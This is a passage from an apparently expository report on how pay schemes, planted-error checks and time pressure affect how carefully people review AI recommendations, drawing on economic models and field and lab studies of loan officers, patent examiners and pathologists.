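A better option is an AI whose mistakes are easy to anticipate. The Wharton summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of applications, and all its errors involve the tenth of applicants who are self-employed. The error rate among those applications is 10%, so a $5 reward is enough for an effort of 0.5, and the officer can accept the rest unread. She still catches half of the errors, but the average cost per application falls from $49.75 to less than $0.50.

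### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose planted-error checks, which make the AI less reliable only where the employer already knows the right answer. The employer plants errors in a random share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus b for each one the worker corrects. She doesn't know which tasks these are, so she chooses the same effort for all of them, where

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

With planted errors, the officer's incentive to check no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If the bank plants errors in 5% of applications and pays $10 for each one caught, the officer's effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. She catches half of the planted errors, so her expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = $0.25 per application, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.01%. If she accepts everything unread, she gets no bonus.

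Planted errors differ from "golden questions", which are questions with known answers that companies use to check people who label data. Golden questions are common on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). If the AI answers a golden question correctly, a labeller can pass by accepting its answer without checking it. Paying for correct answers to golden questions therefore has the same weakness as other accuracy pay. The paper also notes that labellers can collude to defeat such checks. Workers could similarly share a list of planted errors.

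Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated workers. It produced equally precise estimates for about 80% less money than the alternatives with survey data, and about 70% less with protein data. It kept its advantage when the simulated workers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected. These results show that the scheme is efficient if people respond roughly as the theory assumes, but they don't show whether real workers respond that way.

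The model also leaves out an easy way to cheat. Its workers reject an AI answer only when they find a real error. But if the choice is between approving and refusing a loan, an officer can catch every planted error by overriding every recommendation unread. She earns $0.50 per application with no effort, twice what an honest officer earns, and gets nearly all the ordinary applications wrong. To prevent this, the bank would also have to include cases where it knows the AI is right and deduct money for overriding those.

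### Can workers recognise planted errors?

If the officer can tell which applications contain planted errors, she can check those and accept the rest unread. The damage is smaller if she can only partly tell them apart. Suppose she thinks an ordinary application has a 4% chance of containing a planted error, instead of the true 5%. Her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the bank can restore it by raising the bonus to $12.50.

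Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes, because these look exactly like its real errors and the officer can't identify them without checking the answer. But the employer needs a stock of mistakes that someone has already found, and mistakes from an older system may not resemble those of its replacement. Altering correct answers is easier on a large scale but more likely to produce errors that look odd. A small change to a number may fall within the range a careful worker would accept, while a large one is obvious.

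Airports have long experience with this problem. Many countries require them to use threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who miss too many of these pictures must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 such images. The screeners thought that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 8% for threats placed in bags and 65% for threats placed among loose items in trays. The screeners knew that the images were fakes and had just learned what flaws to look for, so they would probably notice fewer during a shift.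 Even so, the gap between bags and trays suggests that how an employer plants an error greatly affects how realistic it seems.

### Side effects and costs of planting

Planted errors can also help people notice real ones without any bonus. People miss a target more often when it is rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on 10% of 250 screens. Adding 50 screens that were more likely to contain a T, and telling students afterwards whether they had been right, raised the share of real Ts they found. The students also took about 8% longer to decide that a screen contained no T. In a later experiment with two possible targets, detection of each target improved in proportion to how often it appeared on the added screens. If the same is true of AI output, planting wrong income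 figures would do little to help a loan officer notice forged documents.

The students in the first experiment almost never reported a T that wasn't there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) found a less encouraging result with harder images. Participants, who were not radiologists, looked for blurred ovals that resembled tumours while ignoring similar ovals with sharp edges. In one condition, two people read each image. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved was used for extra images known to contain a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. With the extra images, people found more real targets but also reported more false ones, and their ability to tell the two apart was about the same as with double reading. The results probably differ because a T, unlike a blurred oval, is unmistakable once seen. Many AI errors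 in loan or claims decisions are similarly ambiguous to the ovals, so planting errors there could also make people override more good advice.

The employer also has to prepare each planted case, pay someone to work on it, and make sure a missed error never reaches a customer. In the theory, it can save money by planting fewer errors and paying a larger bonus for each one caught. Planting an error in one application in 100 and paying a $50 bonus would produce the same effort and expected bonus as planting one in 20 and paying $10, with a fifth as many planted cases. But Becker and colleagues attribute most of the benefit in their experiments to people coming to expect more targets, and that effect would weaken if planted errors were rare.

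### When not checking is the right choice

With planted-error checks, the cost per task stays constant as the AI improves, but the cost per real error caught rises. At an AI error rate of 1%, the bank in the example pays a little over $50 in bonuses for each real error its officers catch. At 0.1%, it pays over $500, because the officers put in the same effort but find a tenth as many errors. At some point, catching an error costs the bank more than letting it through.

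Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates where that point lies for a worker who takes the full cost of errors into account. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above

average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing one)

with everything measured in minutes. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and a missed one causes 600 minutes of work later, the break-even error rate is about 0.85%. Below that, even an employer who could observe effort perfectly shouldn't pay for checking. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, someone has to check 352 of the AI's drafts and find no errors in any of them. An employer therefore has to pay for a good deal of checking before it knows that it can stop.

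Workers who overrate the AI may stop too early, and improving the AI can then reduce their output. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time between doing each project well and finishing more projects. If she overrates the AI, improving it lowers her total output over some range. If she judges it accurately, her output rises as the AI improves, and if she underrates it, her output rises more slowly.

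### When firms stop asking for careful work

An employer can also respond by redesigning the job so that it no longer requires care. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model this choice. A worker can do careful work, which costs her c_H and always succeeds, or passable work, which costs her c_L and succeeds with probability q. (Here q is a fixed number, not the function q(e) above.) The firm sees only whether the work succeeded, so it encourages care by paying a wage for success and nothing for failure. A careful worker gets the wage minus c_H, while a careless one gets q times the wage minus c_L. Careful work is at least as attractive when the wage is at least

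(c_H − c_L) ÷ (1 − q)

The chance that carelessness leads to a visible failure is 1 − q. As this chance approaches zero, the required wage becomes very large, just as it does in Yin and colleagues' model when the AI's error rate approaches zero. But Fahn and colleagues show that AI can raise the required wage even if q stays the same. They assume that AI makes both kinds of work easier but saves more effort on passable work, since it quickly produces an acceptable draft and helps less with getting every detail right.

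Suppose successful work is worth 100 to the firm, q is 0.8, and the worker has no better option elsewhere. AI lowers the cost of careful work from 10 to 8 and of passable work from 6 to 2.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wage needed for careful work | 20 | 30 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | 80 | 70 |
| Wage for passable work | 6 | 2 |
| Firm's profit from passable work | 74 | 78 |

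Before AI, the firm pays for careful work and makes a profit of 80. With AI, it pays for passable work instead, and its profit falls to 78. The worker's gain, after subtracting the cost of her effort, falls from 10 to zero. One piece of work in five now fails, where none did before. If the firm could observe effort, it would pay the worker only the cost of careful work, and AI would raise its profit from 90 to 92.

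The firm in this example would do better to ban AI, but it may not be able to. If workers use AI secretly while the wage for success is still 20, they get 12 from careful work and 14 from passable work, so they stop being careful. The firm's profit falls to 64 until it changes the job. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to AI chatbots, but employees in over 90% used personal AI tools for work.

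The worker would have been better off keeping the careful job, because a wage of 30 would leave her with 22 after accounting for her effort. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find that AI can raise finance workers' earnings for a similar reason. A better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the firm must pay more to motivate her. Whether workers gain or lose depends partly on how cheaply the firm can hire people to do passable work. In Fahn and colleagues' example, the firm would keep paying for careful work if the worker could gain more than 8 in another job.

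The result in the example also depends on which kind of work AI makes easier. Tools that link each claim to its source, for instance, might save more effort on checking than on drafting. If AI instead lowered the cost of careful work from 10 to 6 and of passable work from 6 to 4, the wage needed for careful work would fall to 10, and the firm's profit would rise to 90.

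## Field studies of volume pay and outcome pay in judgement jobs without AI

Patent examiners and loan officers had to choose between quick and careful decisions long before AI could recommend an answer. Economists have studied what happened when employers gave them less time per case, paid them by volume or paid them for good results. These studies are a fair test of whether the multitasking model describes real professionals.

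A loan officer may approve many loans because she is paid a bonus for doing so, because she is lenient by temperament, or because her applicants are unusually good. To isolate the effect of the bonus, researchers compare the same person under different incentives, or groups that differ only in how their employer pays them.

### Patent examiners with less time for each application

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention deserves a patent. She searches earlier patents and publications for similar ideas and writes out the reasons for any refusal. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application. The law presumes that an application is valid, so if an examiner can't find and explain a ground for refusal in the time she has, she must grant the patent. Granting it needs almost no written justification. Examiners with too little time are therefore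 likely to err mostly by granting patents they ought to have refused.

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) tested this prediction on more than a million applications handled by about 9,000 examiners. The patent office expects examiners to finish each application in a set number of hours and enforces this with a quota it monitors every two weeks. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10% to 15%.

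Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after her own promotions, rather than comparing senior examiners with junior ones, because the people who win promotion may always have granted more patents. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promotion shouldn't bring an examiner better inventions. Frakes and Wasserman checked this and found that two things an examiner can't influence changed little with promotion: whether the applicant had already filed in Europe or Japan, and whether the applicant was a large organisation.

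| Grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

(The hours are for inventions in artificial intelligence, one of the fields with the most time. The grant rates cover all fields, and the overall average was 68%.)

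The last column is the more cautious estimate, since examiners also gain experience as they are promoted. Experience alone doesn't seem to make them more generous. Among examiners who stayed in a grade for several years, grant rates eventually fell, then jumped at the next promotion. Higher pay doesn't explain the pattern either, because examiners also get raises within a grade, with no cut in the time they are given, and their grant rates don't keep rising with those raises.

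Weaker supervision is a more serious alternative explanation. At her last two promotions, an examiner gains the authority to sign more decisions alone, and she might grant more patents because fewer people check her work. However, 6.6 of the 10.3 points come before the formal rules on supervision change. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may informally relax before then. But supervisors would also have to become stricter again in the years after each promotion to produce the later falls in grant rates, which seems unlikely.

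The types of refusal also point to a lack of time. Refusing an invention as obvious is especially slow, because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them, whereas one document is enough to show that an invention isn't new. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of refusals that relied on obviousness fell by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 45%. The share of earlier documents cited in granted patents that came from the examiner also fell by 5 points, or by 2 after allowing for experience, which suggests that examiners searched less. Under time pressure, examiners thus seem to have cut the slow checks first, as the theory predicts.

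The extra patents were probably worse than the rest. For about 172,000 of the patents, the applicants also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents from GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than patents from GS-7 examiners. A GS-14 examiner would have granted most of her patents even with more time, so the extra ones must be much weaker than average to lower the success rate this much.

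Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as many hours as a GS-7 examiner would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. They calculate that the savings in later lawsuits would exceed the extra payroll cost. But the companies in those lawsuits would get the savings, while the patent office would pay the examiners. The office also has more reason to worry about delays, which everyone can see, than about the quality of its decisions. In 2008, it called reducing its delays and backlog its "biggest challenge". In 2015, a government inspector found that its policies for reviewing the quality of decisions were largely ineffective.

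### A bank that paid for loan volume

In January 2005, a large American bank changed how it paid about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division. These officers had earned a fixed salary, and now got 80% of it plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score came from the dollar value of the loans they made, a quarter from the number of loans and a quarter from how fast they decided. Officers couldn't get the bonus if later reviews found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory.

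In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) analysed about 30,000 applications to this division in 2004 and 2005. The bank had two personnel computer systems because of an earlier merger, and it moved only the officers recorded in one of them to the new scheme. Officers couldn't switch systems. The assignment wasn't random, but the two groups had similar applicants and made similar loans in 2004, when all officers were on a salary.

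| | Salaried group, 2004 | Salaried group, 2005 | Bonus group, 2004 (still salaried) | Bonus group, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 44.9% | 51.2% | 43.6% | 59.2% |
| Loans larger than the customer requested | 3.5% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 17.4% |
| Loans in default within a year | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

Approvals rose in both groups in 2005, so the bonus can't have caused the whole increase in the bonus group. Subtracting the salaried group's rise of 6.3 points from the bonus group's 15.6 leaves 9.3 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the bank hadn't changed anyone's pay. Agarwal and Ben-David's own estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between officers, is about 8 points.

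The scheme led the bonus group to make about 31% more loans, and its average loan was about 15% larger. The officers also cut about three days from a decision process that had taken around 40. The bank had hoped they would find new customers, but the number and quality of applications hardly changed. The officers instead approved more of the applicants they already had and lent them more money.

Agarwal and Ben-David estimate that the scheme raised the default rate by 1.2 percentage points, or 28% of the salaried group's rate. That is about 44 extra defaults among the 3,680 loans in the bonus group, so the estimate depends on fairly few cases. The bank's risk managers recommended ending the scheme because they were worried by the defaults, and the bank put everyone back on a salary in 2006.

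The approved applicants in the two groups looked equally safe on paper, with similar credit scores. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers on the bonus overlooked warning signs that don't appear in a credit score, such as those they learned of by interviewing the customer. These officers gave nearly twice as much weight to the business's credit score as salaried officers did when deciding whom to approve. They gave about two-thirds less weight to their own risk rating of the applicant, though this second difference could be due to chance. The bank's quality reviews may have missed the problem because the warning signs weren't in the paperwork, if that was all the reviewers saw.

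The defaults probably came partly from ignored warning signs and partly from the officers lending more, since a business can fail to repay an oversized loan even if the officer missed no warning signs. The study can't fully separate these causes or show how much of the effect came from the reward for speed.

### Paying loan officers for repayment

A bank that wants to pay for good decisions must wait to see which borrowers repay. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, avoided the wait by using old loan applications. They recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with about ten years' experience, and asked them to approve or refuse real applications from small businesses. The officers saw only what the original lender had known at the time. The researchers already knew how the loans had turned out, so they could pay the officers the same day.

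In each one-hour session, an officer judged six applications. Four came from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one from an applicant whom the lender had turned down. The officers didn't know this ratio, but it matched what loan officers said they saw at work. Cole and colleagues compared three main pay schemes, with amounts in rupees:

| Pay scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Refuse a loan | Total for approving all six unread | Total for getting all six right |
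|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak outcome-based pay | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Strong outcome-based pay | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Volume pay | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 80 |

Under strong outcome-based pay, an officer who approved every loan earned only a fixed fee of 100 rupees for turning up. An officer with perfect judgement earned another 200 rupees, more than the typical officer's hourly wage of 125. Under volume pay, she earned 40 rupees less than if she had approved everything, because she had to refuse two loans.

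The researchers randomly assigned a scheme to each officer for each session. Over more than 14,000 decisions, they could compare how the same officer decided under different schemes, and how officers on different schemes decided the same application. A lenient officer or an unusually easy application therefore could not distort the results.

Strong outcome-based pay led officers to open about 0.4 more sections of each file than weak outcome-based pay did, when the average was about five. The increase was larger, at 0.8 to 1.2 sections, in sessions where the researchers charged officers 3 rupees for each section beyond the basic details. Officers on strong outcome-based pay were also 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had defaulted, though they approved only slightly fewer loans overall. The lender's profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, on a typical loan of about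 $6,400.

Under volume pay, approvals rose by about 8 percentage points from a baseline of 71%, and officers approved many more of the bad loans. Profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the size of a typical loan. Officers didn't read significantly less than under weak outcome-based pay, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful drop. They also rated the same applicants as safer, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the main analysis. These ratings didn't affect their pay, and the researchers had told them that the experiment's staff would never review the ratings. Perhaps officers missed warning signs, or perhaps they preferred to believe that the loans they were about to approve were sound. Either way, a bank that relied on its officers' ratings would have overestimated the safety of its new loans.

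Even so, officers on volume pay refused about a fifth of applications, although approving everything would have earned them the most. Cole and colleagues attribute this restraint to the officers' concern for their careers and reputations. Differences between officers were also larger than the effect of pay. Under the weak scheme, an officer at the 75th percentile of effort opened 45% more sections than one at the 25th, while moving from weak to strong outcome-based pay raised the number by 23%.

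Overall, the officers made the right decision on 64% of applications. Approving every application would have been right 67% of the time, because four in six were good. But this comparison undervalues the officers' work, because it treats approving a bad loan and refusing a good one as equal mistakes. A default loses the lender much of the loan, while a good loan earns only the interest, so avoiding one default can be worth refusing several good borrowers. A bonus for each right decision would also have treated the two mistakes as equal.

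### What happens when the reward comes later

Cole and colleagues also tested delayed pay by paying officers after 90 days instead of immediately in some sessions. When sections of the file cost money, strong outcome-based pay led officers to open 1.2 more sections than under the weak scheme if they were paid immediately, but about 0.5 fewer if they were paid 90 days later. The delay had less effect on the quality of the loans they approved than on how much they read.

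This is a serious problem for outcome-based pay in real jobs. More than 90% of the defaults in these files came within five months, but a bank would still have to wait that long to know most of the results. In many other jobs the wait is much longer. A patent examiner might have to wait years for a court to rule on a patent she granted, and most patents never reach a court.

Deferring pay had one benefit. Officers approved just as many loans under deferred volume pay as under immediate volume pay, but the loans were more profitable. A bank that insists on paying for volume might therefore do less damage by deferring the pay.

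The researchers also gave some officers on the strong scheme 200 rupees at the start of a session, which they could lose by approving bad loans. Officers without this money had limited liability, so they could not lose anything. Those who received it read somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the money had little effect on profits.

An employer could copy the experiment's main method by mixing old cases with known results into the day's work and paying for those immediately. This would work like a planted-error check, but the employer wouldn't have to invent the mistakes.

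### When faults come back to the worker

Pay for volume doesn't always reduce quality. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windshields. In 1994 and 1995 it moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate. Output per worker rose by 44%, profits rose too, and measured quality stayed about the same.

Safelite's installers had a good reason not to rush. According to Living Economics, an economics teaching site, the company's computer system traced each job to its installer, who had to fix any faulty work at their own expense. Faults were also easy to detect.

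Suppose an installer who is paid per windshield takes an hour to fit one, and can save 12 minutes by rushing. If every fault comes back to him and takes an unpaid hour to fix, rushing raises his earnings only if it increases the chance of a fault by less than 20 percentage points. If only one fault in four comes back, that threshold rises to 80 points. He then has much less reason to be careful, even though the piece rate is the same.

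Fault tracing is a plausible but unproven explanation for Safelite's steady quality, because nobody there compared branches that traced faults with branches that didn't. It fits the other studies. The American bank and the patent office both knew which employee had approved each loan or patent, but a default came too late to affect the loan officer's bonus that year, and an invalid patent rarely came back to the examiner.

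Tracing a bad decision to a worker is harder when an AI system suggested it, because the employer must decide how much of the blame belongs to her. Tracing only her wrong overrides would encourage her to accept every suggestion.

### What changes when an AI supplies the answer

None of these workers had a ready-made answer to accept. Pressure for speed could therefore reduce checking much more in jobs with an AI system than it did at the patent office, where even a senior examiner had to spend many hours on an application. But each skipped check might do less harm, because a good AI system's answer is more likely to be right than a decision to grant an application just because the examiner lacks the time to refuse it. The sizes of the effects in these studies are therefore a poor guide to the effects with AI.

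The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to work with AI. Examiners short of time moved towards the decision that took the least work, which at the patent office was always a grant, so the effect was visible in the grant rate. For a worker with an AI system, the easiest decision is to accept the system's recommendation, whether that is an approval or a refusal. If she stops checking, her approval rate will match the AI's, and her manager may notice nothing unusual.

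The two studies of loan officers are less direct evidence about checking. Both volume schemes rewarded officers for loans made, not applications processed, so they earned nothing for a refusal. This gave them a reason to approve a bad loan even after reading the file carefully. That may have happened in India, where officers on volume pay approved more loans but there was no clear sign that they read less. Paying for every application processed wouldn't favour approval, but it would still reward haste. The patent study is closer to that situation, because the promotions reduced examiners' time without giving them a new financial reason to grant patents.

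The American bank's experience suggests that changing how staff are paid can make automated predictions less reliable. Agarwal and Ben-David built a statistical model from the bank's 2004 loans and used it to predict defaults in 2005. It worked for the salaried officers' loans but not for the bonus group's. Its errors were concentrated among loans larger than the customer had requested, which officers had rarely made before. An AI system trained on past decisions could have the same weakness if a new pay scheme changes which cases people approve and on what terms.

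The strong pay scheme in India would also have given loan officers much less reason to be careful if they had used an accurate AI, because there would have been few errors to catch. A third of the applications in the experiment were bad, so an officer with perfect judgement would have earned about 33 rupees more per application than one who approved everything unread. If an AI had recommended a decision on each application and been wrong on one in 100, perfect checking would have earned the officer at most 1 rupee more per application than accepting every recommendation, because the most expensive mistake, approving a bad loan, cost 100 rupees.

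## Experiments that limit people's time with AI

Several experiments have tested whether people accept more AI output when they are short of time, with mixed results. In some, people with a time limit followed wrong advice more often. In the largest, they followed it about as often as people without a limit but gave far fewer right answers. Nearly all of these experiments created time pressure with a countdown, which works differently from paying people for volume.

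### How a deadline differs from pay for speed

A deadline limits how long a worker can spend checking AI output, whereas a piece rate lets her take longer but earn less. Suppose a loan officer on a piece rate could earn 50 cents a minute by accepting the AI's recommendations unread. Looking at an applicant's bank statements for 20 seconds costs her about 17 cents in lost pay, and looking for 40 seconds costs her about 33 cents. She can do either if she thinks it is worth the money. If she instead receives flat pay and has 30 seconds for each application, she loses nothing by looking for 20 seconds, because she couldn't use the time saved on another application. But she can't look for 40 seconds, however much she cares about the result.

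In the acceptance rule that Holstein and colleagues use, a piece rate raises λ, the cost to an officer of deciding for herself. A deadline mainly lowers P_H, her chance of being right without the AI, because she has to stop before she has finished thinking. Either change can make accepting the AI's answer the better choice. But an employer can offset a piece rate by paying more for correct answers, while a bonus can't restore the time a deadline removes. Experiments with countdowns may therefore overstate how much piece rates reduce slow checks and understate how much they reduce quick ones.

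The comparison group in these experiments is often under some time pressure too, because online participants usually receive a fixed fee and so earn more per hour if they hurry. The measured effect of a time limit is therefore probably smaller than the effect of going from no time pressure to some.

### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

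An assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed in the final answer themselves.

Study 1 had no time limit. Of its 359 participants, 238 could use the assistant and 121 worked without it. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% of those on which the assistant was set to be right and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong. People with access were also more confident in their answers, although about half of the assistant's advice was wrong.

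Study 2 tested whether time pressure makes people follow wrong advice more often, though there was little room for an increase because they already followed it four times out of five. Shaw and Nave recruited 485 people and randomly assigned 228 of them a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The other 257 had no time limit. Everyone could use the assistant on six of the puzzles and did one puzzle without it as a baseline. Answers that didn't arrive in time counted as wrong.

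| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted the assistant | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Right advice followed | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Right answers with the assistant available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Right answers on the puzzle without it | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The time limit cut accuracy by 13 percentage points when the assistant was available and by 14 points on the puzzle without it. It didn't make people follow wrong advice more often. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from people having less time to reason for themselves. They followed right advice less often under the limit, perhaps because some ran out of time after asking the assistant. The apparent change in how well they told right advice from wrong could be due to chance.

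The time limit did affect what happened after people rejected wrong advice. Shaw and Nave pooled the data from their three experiments and looked at the cases in which someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. Under the time limit, people rejected the advice and found the right answer in only 6.2% of these cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than without it. They rejected it and gave a different wrong answer in 13.8%, about 8 points more. (This implies that they followed wrong advice about 80% of the time, more than the 72.3% in the table, perhaps because the two calculations treat unanswered puzzles differently.) An employer who counted overrides would miss this problem, because hurried staff might reject nearly as much bad advice as before but find the right answer less often.

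Using the assistant also took time in this experiment. Participants who used it had 30 seconds to read the puzzle, open the chat, type a question, read the reply and enter an answer. In many jobs the AI's recommendation is already on the screen when the worker opens the case, so accepting it is much quicker than any alternative.

### When the advice is already on the screen

An earlier experiment came closer to that arrangement. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with each case. Others saw it only after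 giving their own answer, which they could then change. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

To create time pressure, some puzzles had a 60-second timer that turned red when it ran out, though participants could carry on working. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the recommendation with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with the timers kept up their speed after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. They may have got better at the puzzles, or they may have formed a habit of hurrying. If it was a habit, employees might not return to careful work immediately after their employer dropped a volume target.

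In the second experiment, each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. This time the timers had a clear effect, raising overreliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle. The rise was smaller, from 36% to 44%, among those who had to answer first. Overreliance did not rise in another group, which received a random mixture of early advice, late advice and no advice.

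Despite the extra overreliance, people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle were nearly as accurate with timers (74%) as without them (77%), counting an inferior medicine as half right. They took 41 seconds per puzzle with timers instead of 76. At those speeds, a person could finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 16 and earn about 22 points instead of 12, but would also lose about twice as many points to mistakes. Whether that is better for an employer depends on how serious the mistakes are. Without any AI, accuracy was much lower with timers (51%) than without them (66%).

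Giving people less time can also reduce their reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. People usually relied on the advice less when they had less time to revise their answers. This fits with the other results if people in a hurry do whatever is quickest. Accepting the advice is quickest when it is on the screen from the start, and keeping their own answer is quickest when they already have one. When they have to type a question to get advice, asking may be no quicker than guessing. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it matches the behaviour of the American patent examiners, who granted more patents when they had less time because a refusal took more work.

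Time pressure can also make people worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are only slightly better than chance at this task, and the AI was wrong on half of the reviews. Participants normally earned a bonus of $0.50 for each correct judgement. In the timed part, they earned it only if they also finished within 30 seconds.

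When the timer was running, participants who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT alongside the advice were less likely to correct a mistake after good advice and more likely to abandon a right answer after bad advice. The timer therefore made them worse at deciding when to accept advice. Across the experiment, people averaged 20 seconds on each timed review and 30 seconds on the others, so most could have worked at their normal pace and still earned the bonus. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". A purely financial account of deadlines leaves out this kind of anxiety, which a visible clock or a daily quota might also cause at work.

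### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Most of this evidence comes from people doing unfamiliar puzzles. The tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts on familiar work, and most of them had more than 15 years' experience. They judged 20 images in each round, first alone and later with the AI, and half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise. Giving the AI more weight may have been sensible, because the experts' own estimates were less accurate when they hurried. When they worked alone, their average error was 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, it was 11.7 points without the countdown and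 12.2 with it.

The countdown did not make automation bias more common. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert first placed an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, and then moved to the wrong side after wrong advice. This happened in 19 of the 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of the 280 with it, or about 7% each. But in these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Experts in a hurry may have moved further towards a bad estimate once they started to follow it. However, each average comes from only 19 assessments that varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

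Counting only changes that cross a threshold also misses smaller shifts. An expert who moves from 60% to 45% because of a wrong AI estimate has become less accurate, but she is still above 25%, so the case doesn't count. This is one reason average reliance could rise while the number of recorded mistakes stayed the same. Rosbach and colleagues add that pathologists usually feel time pressure from the number of cases they have to get through, not from a countdown on each one.

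### Tasks that take minutes or hours

Programmers and policy analysts often ask AI for help many times during a task, using parts of the answers and rewriting others. They rarely face a single recommendation to accept or reject. To study this kind of work, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded the developers' screens and keystrokes, then used a language model to estimate how many extra steps an average person would have needed without AI. The offloading score is these extra steps as a share of the estimated total without AI.

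The average score was 0.45 for developers with one hour and 0.31 for those with four. Developers with one hour used the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% for those with four, and rejected it in 15.6%, compared with 22.8%. The AI tools were real and the researchers planted no errors, so this is a more realistic picture of hurried work than most. More conventional measures, such as the share of the final code that came from the AI, differed in the same direction or showed little difference, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

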